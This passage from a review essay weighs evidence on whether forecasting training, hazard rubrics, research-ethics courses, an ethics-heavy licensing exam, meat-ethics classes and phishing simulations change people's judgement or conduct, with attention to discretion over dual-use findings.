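| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The gains are consistent but small. On yes-or-no questions, improving from 0.44 to 0.40 is equivalent to always putting 55% on the right answer instead of 53%. The training is still worthwhile, since it took only 45 minutes and its effect lasted for months. Results in teams were less consistent, and in the first week of questions in year 2, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38). Selecting the right people was associated with a much larger difference. Mellers and colleagues put the best 2% of first-year forecasters together in elite teams, which scored 0.25 in the first week, although that figure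 reflects both their ability and the benefit of working together.

Even these modest gains are in dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), a reanalysis in *Psychological Science*, which had also published the experiment, used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying ability from their forecasts. Once the model accounted for other variables, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. Participants chose which questions to answer and how often to update, so a better score needn't mean greater ability. But Mellers and colleagues had found that training still helped after they adjusted for the timing and number of forecasts. An employer might not care whether training improves ability or just habits, as long as the forecasts improve.

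Everyone in the tournament could see their own scores, so the comparison shows the effect of training, not of scoring. Scoring alone may do little. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) gave some people a score after every judgement and found that their calibration didn't improve. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they claim to be 70% sure. People who were more open to evidence against their own views were better calibrated throughout, but didn't improve any faster. But Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice found that less than half an hour of training modestly improved 153 business students' forecasts of American football games.

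The main technique in the tournament training is to start from how often similar things have happened. This is hard to apply to the misuse of research because there are so few known cases. But some parts of a disclosure decision are ordinary forecasts. An AI researcher who believes everyone will know about her finding within a month could write that prediction down and check it, as could a biologist who expects a rival laboratory to publish the same method by spring. A laboratory could collect and score dozens of these predictions a year. The scores would test one of the most common excuses for disclosure, that the information will soon be public anyway, though they would not show how much harm a disclosure does.

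### Agreement with a rubric

Raters can agree closely about hazardous material if someone tells them exactly what to look for. Two recent studies asked people to grade AI models' answers to dangerous scientific questions. In *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), two people sorted 250 answers into four levels: refusal, general concepts, partial technical detail, or a complete procedure. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

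*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison, because the same three raters graded the same answers in two ways. The raters, all doctoral candidates in relevant fields, scored answers to 173 questions on feasibility (how feasible the answer would be to carry out) and novelty (how hard the information would be to find elsewhere), using a written definition for each level. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as kappa, was 0.81 for feasibility and 0.77 for novelty. It was only 0.57 when they gave a single score for overall harmfulness. Li and colleagues think the raters privately differed in how they weighed, say, detailed instructions for something minor against vague ideas about something terrible. Agreement on a combined score was 0.83, but this is partly because the formula includes a severity level that was the same for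 all three raters.

The reviewers in the iGEM study also had a structured form, so structure alone can't explain the difference. It probably matters whether raters can find the answer in the text. They can check a text for quantities and ordered steps, but it won't show them how likely a stranger is to misuse a project. The choice of cases matters too, because Zhu and colleagues included answers from every level, including flat refusals, which are easy to classify, while the iGEM projects were all doubtful.

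Agreement also doesn't show that experts are right. Two reviewers who go only by an official list of pathogens will agree about every paper, giving a kappa of 1, and both will miss any hazard the list leaves out. Disagreement is more informative, because if one expert rates a project 1 and another rates it 4, at least one of them must be wrong, provided they mean the same thing by risk. They may not, since two experts can agree about the odds of harm but differ over what odds the public should have to bear, and training in biology wouldn't settle that.

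Consistency can still improve accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results, then applied it to new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, although they only applied each clinician's own weighting consistently. A rubric for hazards might help in the same way. But the researcher could check the answers against independent diagnoses of 861 patients, and there is no comparable record for dual-use research. A rubric that gave too much weight to the wrong factor would repeat that error in every judgment.

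### Teaching rules and teaching judgement

Rules are easier to teach than judgement because the teacher has an answer key. A student can sort fifty texts by how much usable detail they contain and learn at once which ones she got wrong. That meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so she should improve, though only at applying the rubric. If the question is whether to tell a friend about an unexpected result, the teacher can mark her answer only against a personal opinion. The iGEM experts often disagreed with one another, so even a student who learned to imitate one of them perfectly would often have disagreed with another.

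Greene, Alexanian and Palmer propose several ways to narrow such disagreements, none of which they tested. Reviewers could receive background facts, such as how often projects of a given kind succeed and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse them. Forms could require reviewers to write down what might be harmed and how, instead of just giving a number, so others could see where they differ. Where experts already nearly agree, an institution could turn their view into a rule. For example, participants recommended better biosecurity for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so projects on mind-altering drugs could have it by default. A course could include all of this, and would teach facts, habits and rules more than a talent for sensing danger.

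Disagreements over how much risk is acceptable need another remedy. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer point to US nuclear regulators, who assume a very low level of risk that virtually everyone would accept and require whatever measures are needed to stay below it, though they concede that the risks of research are far harder to model than those of a power station. More practically, they suggest making precautions less burdensome, since people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on a precaution that is almost no burden. The AI researcher could make a habit of telling friends that she never discusses unreleased models, whether or not she has anything to hide, and ask a colleague about the finding the next morning. She then wouldn't have to work out how dangerous the finding was before answering her friend.

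## What responsible-conduct courses change on tests

Few scientists take a course on dual-use hazards, but many have to take one in the responsible conduct of research, and evaluators have studied these courses far more often. The courses rarely dwell on dangerous information, but they try to improve ethical judgement, so their results help show whether teaching can improve it at all. People score about half a standard deviation higher afterwards, on average. The gain is at most half as large in compulsory courses, in unpublished evaluations and on tests that the course's own staff didn't write.

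### What a typical course contains

Serious cases of misconduct led American authorities, including the National Institutes of Health, to make this training a condition of some grants in the early 1990s. A more everyday reason for the training is that newcomers otherwise pick up the norms of research haphazardly on the job, as the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) points out.

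A typical course covers experiments on people and animals, authorship, intellectual property, data handling, and relations between students and their supervisors. Some courses run for days, with role plays and group discussion, while others are online modules that people click through alone. Institutions have to document that large numbers of staff completed the training, which favours online modules with multiple-choice questions. According to *Fostering Accountability*, a 2025 article on how institutions can promote integrity, the resulting training is often tedious, can even make people cynical, and is often badly matched to their work. For example, a laboratory worker who never handles biological samples may have to study the rules on human subjects.

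These courses treat discretion mainly as a duty to protect research participants' privacy. Of the 15 tests that van Loon and colleagues examined in detail, six had questions on privacy or confidentiality, such as what counts as a data breach. None had questions about when a researcher might be justified in breaking a confidence, or about ethical concerns over new technology. One test described a scientist whose findings could have serious, unintended and harmful consequences, and students had to choose the right response from four options. This was the closest any of the tests came to covering information hazards.

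### Three attempts at an average

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training* (Mumford, 2017) describes a 2009 meta-analysis by Mumford and colleagues that averaged the effect sizes from 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences. The evaluations had 3,041 participants, most of them doctoral students. The average effect was 0.42, which Mumford calls weak but beneficial. Most of the evaluations used general tests of moral reasoning, often the Defining Issues Test, which presents dilemmas and scores how consistently people put principles ahead of self-interest or convention.

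Watts and colleagues (2017), a group that included Mumford, published a much larger meta-analysis, *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* It drew on 66 studies with 10,069 participants and found an overall effect of 0.48, close to the conventional mark for a medium one. The overall figure hides large differences:

| Group of results | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 |
| Ethical decision-making | 0.51 |
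| Moral judgement | 0.25 |
| Perceptions of others | about 0 |
| Voluntary courses | 0.52 |
| Compulsory courses | 0.26 |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 0.59 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.25 |
| Tests written by the course's own staff | 0.77 |
| Standard tests | 0.32 |

None of these outcomes is observed conduct. Even "ethical decision-making" means choosing a response to a written scenario. Mumford explains that evaluators avoid measuring real breaches partly because breaches are rare and partly because watching for them raises its own ethical problems.

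The average also covers more than research ethics. A European team did a stricter meta-analysis in 2022, and only 13 of the 66 studies met its criteria. It excluded 36 because they weren't about the conduct of research; the earlier review had included courses in professional ethics for nurses, for example. The team ended up with 30 studies and 75 effect sizes, and analysed outcomes separately where it had enough data. For judgement, it estimated an average effect of 0.33, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.50, after correcting for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature.

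In that analysis, gains were larger for "behaviour" than for judgement, but the behaviour category included what people planned to do and how confident they were of doing it. One measure of behaviour was how carelessly people filled in a questionnaire. The 15 tests that van Loon and colleagues reviewed are similarly limited. Only two cover behaviour, and both rely on what respondents report about themselves or others.

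### Volunteers, unpublished studies and home-made tests

Self-selection probably explains part of the gap between voluntary and compulsory courses. People who sign up for an ethics course are likely to be interested in it, and interested people tend to learn more. If so, the 0.52 for voluntary courses overstates what the same teaching would do for everyone else, and an employer that plans to train all its staff should expect something closer to 0.26. Compulsory courses could also be larger, duller or more reliant on online modules, which may explain some of the gap. The 2022 analysis found that compulsory courses produced smaller gains in knowledge but not in other outcomes.

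Publication bias is the most likely reason for the second gap. Researchers are less inclined to write up a finding that a course did nothing, and journals are less inclined to accept it, so published studies overstate the average effect. If there were one unpublished evaluation for every published one, and the two kinds had the average effects Watts and colleagues found, the true average would be (0.59 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.42. With three unpublished evaluations for each published one, it would be (0.59 + 3 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.335. Nobody knows the real ratio, and unpublished studies may also have looked at weaker courses or used worse methods. The 2022 analysis found hardly any gap, with 0.55 for peer-reviewed work and 0.50 for the rest, although it had few unpublished results to compare.

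The third gap matters most for deciding what students have learned. Staff who write their own test naturally ask about what they taught. In one evaluation of a short digital game about research ethics, students had to identify which of several activities does not count as a contribution to a paper. A student who has just played the game should get that right, so the evaluator can report a large effect, but only on a narrow piece of knowledge. Standard tests have the opposite weakness. The Defining Issues Test showed no significant improvement in any study in the 2022 analysis, including some where students improved a lot on other measures, perhaps because it is too general to register what a short course on authorship and data teaches.

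The benefit may therefore lie between 0.32 and 0.77. For discretion, the lower figure seems the better guide, because employers worry most about hazards that no teacher anticipated. The three gaps overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. For example, a home-made test may produce an impressive result, which then gets published. But a compulsory course evaluated with a standard test could easily have a smaller effect than either average.

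### Courses that left some answers worse

Many of the courses in the 2009 meta-analysis had outside funding, and Mumford and his colleagues wondered whether routine courses worked as well. Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) examined this in *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*. They contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools, and 40 agreed to enrol their courses. The test was completed by 173 participants, who read about a situation in their own field and, at each turn in the story, picked two responses from a list of eight to twelve.

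The average change was −0.08, or practically nothing. Decisions on the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, got worse. Participants became better at recognizing the circumstances and considering their own motives, but worse at seeking help and considering other people's perspectives. They also became more willing to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility. Antes and colleagues suggest that some students may have become overconfident, assuming they were ethical because they had taken the training.

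These results are a warning for anyone who wants to teach discretion, because someone who finds a hazard that no rule covers needs to ask for help, and students did this less readily after the courses. But the evidence that the courses did harm is weaker than the evidence that they achieved little. The study compared the same people before and after on many separate scales, and some scores will fall by chance. It also had only about four participants per course, too few to show whether a few bad courses lowered the average. Still, an average effect of −0.08 in 173 people is hard to reconcile with a typical benefit of 0.42.

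A course that Mumford and his colleagues designed at the University of Oklahoma produced the opposite result on tests from the same family. The university gives it to every graduate student with a stipend, about 600 a year. Over two days, senior doctoral students lead junior students through ten blocks of cases and role plays. Students practise strategies such as predicting the consequences of a decision, questioning their own judgement and considering everyone it affects. The average gain was 0.91, and Mumford reports that it held up for five years as instructors changed.

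Ordinary courses may be poor and the Oklahoma course good, but the Oklahoma course may also prepare people for the test, because the same group chose the strategies, wrote the test and decided which answers were best. The group has some evidence that the test measures more than familiarity with the course, since people who score badly tend to be more narcissistic and cynical, and to have seen more unethical practice at work. In separate experiments, the group prompted people to use the strategies, for instance by reflecting on their own experience. Those who used them effectively made better decisions, but they may have been better at such problems to begin with. A trial in which another group ran the course and wrote the test would be much more convincing.

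The most pessimistic assessment comes from Marusic and colleagues (2016), who reviewed ways of preventing research misconduct for Cochrane, which is known for strict reviews of medical evidence. As van Loon and colleagues quote them, they found "very low-quality evidence" that training had some effect on attitudes, and only minimal or short-lived effects on knowledge. This seems to contradict Watts and colleagues, who found the largest gains in knowledge, but the two reviews covered different studies, and Marusic and colleagues also included efforts to prevent plagiarism. In addition, a meta-analyst can calculate a precise-looking average from weak studies, while Cochrane's reviewers grade how trustworthy the evidence is. It is reasonable to believe that students usually know more after a course, but there is much less reason to trust any particular figure for how much their judgement improves.

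### Which kinds of course do better

Mumford reports that the best courses in the 2009 meta-analysis lasted more than nine hours, used realistic cases, spread out several kinds of practice exercise, and involved a lot of contact between teachers and students. Such courses had effects of 0.5 to 0.7. Later analyses disagree on most of these features. The first column of results below combines several analyses that Watts, Mumford and their colleagues published in 2017.

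| Feature of the course | 2017 analyses | 2022 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | under 8 hours (0.61) better than 16 hours or more (0.39) | over 5 hours better overall, but no difference for knowledge or judgement taken separately |
| Work on realistic cases | better | better, especially if students imagine facing the problem themselves |
| Repeated practice | better | no advantage |
| Several expert teachers | better | too little information to tell |
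| Online and face-to-face teaching combined | better | no advantage |
| Students all from one field | better | no advantage |
| Teaching of rules and guidelines | better | better for knowledge, worse overall |

The results on course length can mislead. Short courses often teach facts and test them straight away, which produces large effects. Longer courses more often aim at moral reasoning, which changes slowly. When analysts pool the results, short courses therefore show larger effects, even if an extra day would have helped every one of them.

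Working on realistic cases is the course feature with the most consistent support. In the 2022 analysis, working out how one would deal with a case oneself, including the emotions and pressures involved, was associated with larger gains in knowledge and judgement than discussing the case from the outside. One of the 2017 analyses likewise found modest effects for general discussion (0.31) and for training people to follow norms (0.37). Yet in a survey of 99 people who teach research integrity in Europe, half considered case discussion the best approach. For discretion, the test results would favour an exercise in which a classmate plays a curious friend who keeps asking questions, rather than a debate about whether another scientist should have published.

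The format may also need to match the content. Another of the 2017 analyses found that reasoning was best taught face to face, while online teaching worked best for rules. An online module might therefore be adequate for teaching staff to handle labelled information but prepare them poorly for a finding that nobody has labelled.

This advice rests on comparisons between courses, and nobody assigned the features at random. Teachers who write realistic cases may also be more enthusiastic or skilled, and their students may learn more for that reason. The 2022 team tried to separate these influences statistically and registered its hypotheses in advance, which makes the result on cases more credible. But it picked its final models from hundreds of candidates, and the best of them explained 95% or more of the variation between groups of studies. With only 30 studies, some of that fit is probably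 luck. Cases and personal involvement are a sensible bet for course designers, but the next analysis could easily rank the other features differently.

### Whether the gains last

Most evaluations can't show whether gains last. Van Loon and colleagues found that evaluators often test people just before a course and again just after it, and they recommend checking after three months, a year or two years. At Oklahoma, Mumford and his colleagues asked students who had taken the course six months earlier, along with untrained doctoral students and faculty members, to think aloud about ethical problems. The trained students paid more attention to other people's perspectives, likely consequences and backup plans, while the other two groups relied more on their own experience and values. The difference is encouraging, but the groups may have already differed before the course.

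*Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) is a stronger test of what helps people keep using what they learned. It followed three cohorts of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine. The first cohort (109 students) took an existing course, and the next two (195 students in total) took a version revised to be more culturally inclusive. Students who took the revised course scored higher on professional decision-making, but they were from later years and could have differed from the first cohort in other ways. The course taught strategies known as SMART, which *Professional Decision-Making in Research (PDR)* defines as seeking help, managing emotions, anticipating consequences, recognising rules and context, and testing one's assumptions and motives. All five would help someone deciding what to tell a friend about an unexpected result.

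The researchers then randomly assigned students in the two later cohorts to a control group or to five months of monthly follow-up. Each month, students in the follow-up group described a recent professional challenge, how they had handled it, and how they planned to use the strategies in future. At the end, they didn't report using the strategies more than the control group did. Yet most of the 11 students the researchers interviewed thought the follow-up had made them more reflective and deliberate.

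Students who had scored poorly before the course were still scoring higher than they had then six months after it. This is hopeful, since they have the most to learn, but the result needs a control group to be convincing. Some people score badly on a first test because they are tired or unlucky, and they usually do better the next time even if they have learned nothing.

Other recent evaluations show more about what participants like than about what they retain. In *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, a 2025 study, participants enjoyed hearing about their colleagues' experiences, and several wanted longer sessions. Some also reported that institutional and social structures could stop them from applying what they had learned. Evans and van der Steen (2026), in *Research integrity in practice*, studied integrity training that was built into a research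 programme on end-of-life care to keep the teaching continuous and close to people's work. They analysed the team's written reflections, which can show how people experienced the training but can't provide a before-and-after score. If people forget the training because they rarely use it, teaching it inside a research team is a plausible remedy, but nobody has yet compared this approach with separate courses in a controlled trial that tests participants a year later.

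## Whether ethics teaching changes conduct

Responsible-conduct courses raise test scores, but few researchers have checked whether people behave differently afterwards. In *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, for example, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they were likely to accept corporate funding. The median fell from 3 to 2 out of 5 right after the session, but three months later it was back at 3. These ratings don't show whether participants actually accepted such funding. A few studies measure conduct more directly, using scientists' own admissions, public records of misconduct, or receipts from campus restaurants.

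### Training, mentoring and admitted misbehaviour

In 2002, Melissa Anderson of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues surveyed American biomedical and social scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. They received replies from 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career researchers, about half of those they could reach. In *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research* (2007), they compared the scientists' training and mentoring with their admissions in eight categories of problematic behaviour, adjusting for gender, field, type of doctorate and whether the degree came from abroad.

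Early-career scientists who had received mentoring about ethics, mentoring about research or personal mentoring admitted to less misbehaviour, while those mentored about finances or professional survival admitted to more. Those with formal training in research ethics admitted to more misbehaviour in handling data. But mid-career scientists who had taken a separate ethics course, and whose other classes had also covered ethics, admitted to less misbehaviour in three categories: breaking policies, misusing funds and cutting corners.

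A survey of this kind could not justify the headline of LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007). A scientist who has learned that dropping awkward data points is wrong may be more likely to remember and report doing it. The result could also be due to chance. If training had no effect and each of the eight categories had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). The mentoring results are also hard to interpret because people partly choose their mentors. Working in a ruthless laboratory may make someone more likely both to need advice on survival and to cut corners. In Anderson's own, more measured summary, instruction makes people familiar with policies but has little effect on attitudes or later misconduct.

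By contrast, *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* reports that people with ethics training at one Ethiopian university admitted to less misconduct in every category. But the comparison did not adjust for other differences between trained and untrained people, and staff in clinical schools admitted to more misconduct than staff elsewhere. If the clinical schools also offered less training, the difference could come from the schools.

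### A change in an examination

Unlike surveys, a natural experiment can sometimes show how the same people would have behaved without ethics teaching, because an outside event changes what some people learn for reasons unrelated to their honesty. American financial regulators accidentally created one when they revised the Series 66, an exam for people who want to sell investment advice.

Until the end of 2009, 80% of the questions on the Series 66 exam covered rules and ethics, such as when an adviser may take possession of a client's money and the duty to put the client's interests first. In January 2010 the share fell to 50% to make room for more technical material, not to test the effect on advisers' misconduct. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), the state regulators' official description of the revised exam, lists topics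 such as financial ratios, inflation risk and the time value of money.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used it for that purpose. They studied the records of nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017. A public database lists their misconduct, from failing to explain a risk to forging signatures and theft, and about one in twelve has misconduct on record. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, the researchers compared those who had passed the old exam with those who had passed the new one, taking experience into account. Two such advisers have the same managers and face the same markets, so a financial crisis or a corrupt firm should affect both.

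Advisers who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in a given year than those who had passed the newer one. As a hypothetical example, if 8 in every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, about 6 in 1,000 who passed the older one would.

The main threat to this conclusion is that something else changed along with the questions, as the pass mark apparently did. In *The NEW Series 66 Exam*, an online discussion among candidates, one person wrote that it was now 75, and another was relieved to have passed the old exam in December with 72. According to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010), the pass mark for a related exam also rose on 1 January, from 68.5% to 72%. A higher mark should have kept out some weaker candidates. If they were also the more careless ones,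 the later group should have behaved better, but it behaved worse. Timing is a more serious problem, because candidates who hurried to sit the exam before the change may have differed from those who waited, and people who qualified before 2010 started their careers in a different job market.

Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that neither selection nor knowledge of particular rules fully explains the difference. In *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT's business school, Walsh reports that the gap also appeared for fraud and theft, which people know are wrong without studying for an exam. The records include only detected misconduct, and an adviser who knows the rules well might be better at hiding a breach. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that ethics teaching can change conduct at work, because the sample is huge and the outcome doesn't rely on advisers' own reports.

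The effect varied among advisers. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, explains that the least experienced advisers responded most, while the exam made little or no difference to people who already had misconduct on their records. He calls this "priming", meaning that early exposure to ethics prepares people for later temptations. Walsh adds that advisers in firms where misconduct was common were often completely unaffected. Treating good conduct as a skill can explain why beginners gained most, but it less easily explains why advisers in those firms often gained nothing. Their results suggest that colleagues can undo the effect of what an adviser has learned.

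### Meat purchases after an ethics class

Researchers can test ethics teaching in a classroom by choosing which students receive it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had reason to expect little effect. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), he could find only four studies of what students did after ethics teaching, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations. Together they suggested no overall effect. In other research, he and Joshua Rust had found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors, including in whether they stole library books.

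*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment on whether studying the ethics of eating meat changes what students buy. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change, while Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, predicted that students would buy less meat. In 2017 the researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page argument against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film. The other did much the same with an argument for giving to charity. The researchers then obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The students didn't know that anyone would look at their purchases, so they had no reason to change them to make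 a good impression.

Students were not assigned truly at random. In the spring, the researchers opened places in paired discussion groups a few at a time, which spread students between the groups more or less by chance, but they couldn't do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants also chose their topics, and everyone who taught the meat class was a vegetarian.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, followed this up with classes from 2019, most of which had teaching assistants who ate meat. This time every student in the experiment studied meat ethics, and half of the discussion groups watched the film. For comparison, the researchers used students outside the classes with neighbouring identity numbers. These are the shares of purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, that contained meat:

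| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat ethics | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2017, charity ethics | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2019, meat ethics with film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2019, meat ethics without film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2019, not in the classes | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In 2017, meat's share of purchases fell by about an eighth (6.3 / 51.6). Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the fall came from many people cutting back a little. The 2019 results also show a fall, but they are less certain because only 113 of the taught students had usable receipts. Among students who weren't shown the film, the fall in meat's share of larger purchases could easily be chance, though the fall in its share of all purchases, from 30% to 25%, was just statistically significant. Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut back about as much as the others, so a vegetarian role model doesn't seem essential.

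One part of the first experiment found no difference between the groups. The researchers sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only a third of the vouchers were used, too few to detect a modest effect. Among the students who used one, about 10% in each group spent it on a meal without meat.

Changing students' opinions about meat did not reliably change what they bought. After the 2017 class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But the correlation between that opinion and a student's later meat purchases was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. In 2019, some students agreed that they would eat factory-farmed meat no more than once a week for at least a month. According to till receipts, 32% of their larger purchases still included meat, compared with 47% for everyone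 else. This is the gap between intending and acting in Rest's four-step model.

Teaching can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Students who had read the argument against spending on luxuries were slightly less inclined to give them up than students who had spent the week on the ethics of eating meat (d = −0.25). The students who read about luxuries may have resented the challenge, or the reading may have made them realise how much they would have to give up.

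### Practices that researchers consider minor

Most lapses in research fall short of fraud, and the people responsible often see little wrong with them. In *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity*, Entradas, Feng and Sousa (2026) asked 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities whether they had engaged in any of twelve questionable practices, without calling them questionable. About 91% admitted to at least one, and the average was 4.3. The most common were adding authors who had contributed too little, citing papers without consulting the original source, and skimping on the literature review. Respondents generally saw the common practices as less serious than the rare ones. They judged using someone else's idea without credit to be the most serious, and 94% said they had never done it.

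Age, gender, seniority, field and number of publications together explained 3% of the variation in how many practices people admitted to. When Entradas and colleagues added how serious each person considered the practices, the figure rose to 15%. Perceived seriousness is the only one of these factors that a teacher can do much to change. A course might, for example, persuade a researcher that giving a colleague courtesy authorship misleads anyone who reads that colleague's CV.

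A difference of one standard deviation in perceived seriousness was associated with about 0.85 fewer of the twelve practices. If a course raised perceived seriousness by half a standard deviation, about as much as courses typically raise test scores, and the association were entirely causal, people would commit roughly 0.42 fewer practices, a reduction of about 10%.

The true figure is probably lower. Someone who has already added a friend's name to a paper has a motive to call the practice harmless, so the behaviour may shape the opinion. The researchers also asked about both in the same survey, which encourages people to give consistent answers. Only 17% of those they contacted replied. The meat experiments are another reason for caution, because opinions in them changed a lot but were only loosely tied to purchases. Entradas and colleagues recommend training, but they don't expect awareness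 to be enough unless institutions also change how they evaluate researchers.

Perceived seriousness is still a sensible target for teaching discretion. The AI researcher who tells her dangerous finding as a funny story over dinner sees the story as gossip, much as the Portuguese researchers may have seen courtesy authorship as good manners. She hasn't weighed the harm and decided to accept it.

### How long the effects last and how far they reach

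The effects of a single class may last for weeks or months. Schwitzgebel and colleagues saw no sign of fading in 2017, but most of their receipts covered only a few weeks after the class, and the pandemic prevented them from following the 2019 students for longer, as they had planned. They describe another experiment, by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020), that ran for an academic year. After a class on the climate and health effects of meat, the share of students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to about its original level.

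The advisers' exam seems to have had a more lasting influence. When Wells Fargo's fake-accounts scandal broke in 2016, advisers who had passed the old exam were the most likely to leave the bank, at least six years after taking it. They had studied for a qualification they needed and then worked under the same rules every day, which may have helped them remember what they had learned.

Even if all these effects are real, about three-quarters of the misconduct and seven-eighths of the meat-eating continued after the teaching.

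None of the studies measured whether people withheld information. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose eating meat partly because students face an obvious choice a few times a day, at meals, and can easily tell whether they have kept to their decision. They contrast this with avoiding dishonesty, where people find excuses and may not notice that they are making a choice. Discretion has the same difficulty. The advisers' misconduct is somewhat closer to discretion, because it happened at work and money was at stake, but the advisers had written rules about what they could do. Their misconduct is therefore a better guide to protecting labelled information than to handling a finding nobody has assessed.

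Research ethics also differs from discretion in that it usually requires people to disclose information. The twelve practices in the Portuguese survey include choosing not to report findings that contradict one's own theories and failing to disclose a conflict of interest. The sociologist Robert Merton counted the public sharing of findings among the basic norms of science. A course that successfully taught researchers to report everything could therefore make them less willing to withhold a dangerous result, and none of these studies would have detected that effect.

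## Security awareness training in field trials

Randomised trials that measure conduct are much larger for security training than for ethics teaching, because employers can send their staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks. In the largest of three recent trials, training prevented about one click in eight. The other two found no benefit. Simple leaflets about strangers who phone or visit have had much larger effects, but the effects soon faded.

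### Annual and embedded training

Most large employers use two kinds of training. One is annual training, in which everyone takes the same online course. At UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, new employees take it within a few weeks of joining. They watch videos about threats such as phishing and answer quiz questions, and a year later the personnel system assigns the course again.

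Embedded training starts with a phishing simulation. The employer sends a fake email containing a link, for example about a change to the holiday policy. Anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining that the email was a test and how to spot the next one. People who ignore the email hear nothing more about it. A few weeks later, the employer repeats the process with a different email.

The idea behind embedded training is that people learn best when they make a real decision and immediately find out that it was wrong. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise also include quick, clear feedback. But an employee who ignored the simulated phishing email because she was busy gets no feedback, and she may be just as easy to fool next time.

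### The hospital trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) evaluated both kinds of training at UC San Diego Health. In 2023 the organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of just under 4,000 and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Control group members who clicked saw only an error page. In each of the other four groups, people who clicked received a different lesson, which was either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, based on either a generic example or the email they had just clicked on.

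The emails used ten different lures, and the order varied between employees. These are the shares of people who clicked on seven of them:

| Subject of the email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
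| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Averaged across all ten lures, about 12% of the trained groups clicked, compared with nearly 14% of the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a plausible range of 5% to 14%. Training therefore probably helped, but the choice of lure mattered far more. Across all groups, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the weakest lure and 30.8% on the strongest. An employer that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than 90% without any training.

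The 1.7-point drop is an average for everyone in the trained groups, including people who had never clicked and so had never seen a lesson. The share of all staff who had clicked at least once rose from 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. So perhaps three in ten members of the trained groups had already seen a lesson when a typical email arrived. If the whole benefit came from them, their click rate fell by five or six points. The lessons may therefore help the people who see them more than the average implies, but the employer's risk still depends on everyone who receives the email.

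Every employee had to take the annual training, so there was no control group. Ho and colleagues instead compared people who had taken the course recently with people who had taken it many months earlier. Time since the course made no detectable difference. The odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for every extra 30 days, whereas a fading benefit would have raised them. This method can't detect a benefit that lasts undiminished all year, because both groups would still have it. But such a benefit would be surprising, since earlier studies found that what people learn from these courses fades within months.

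### Why the lessons change so little

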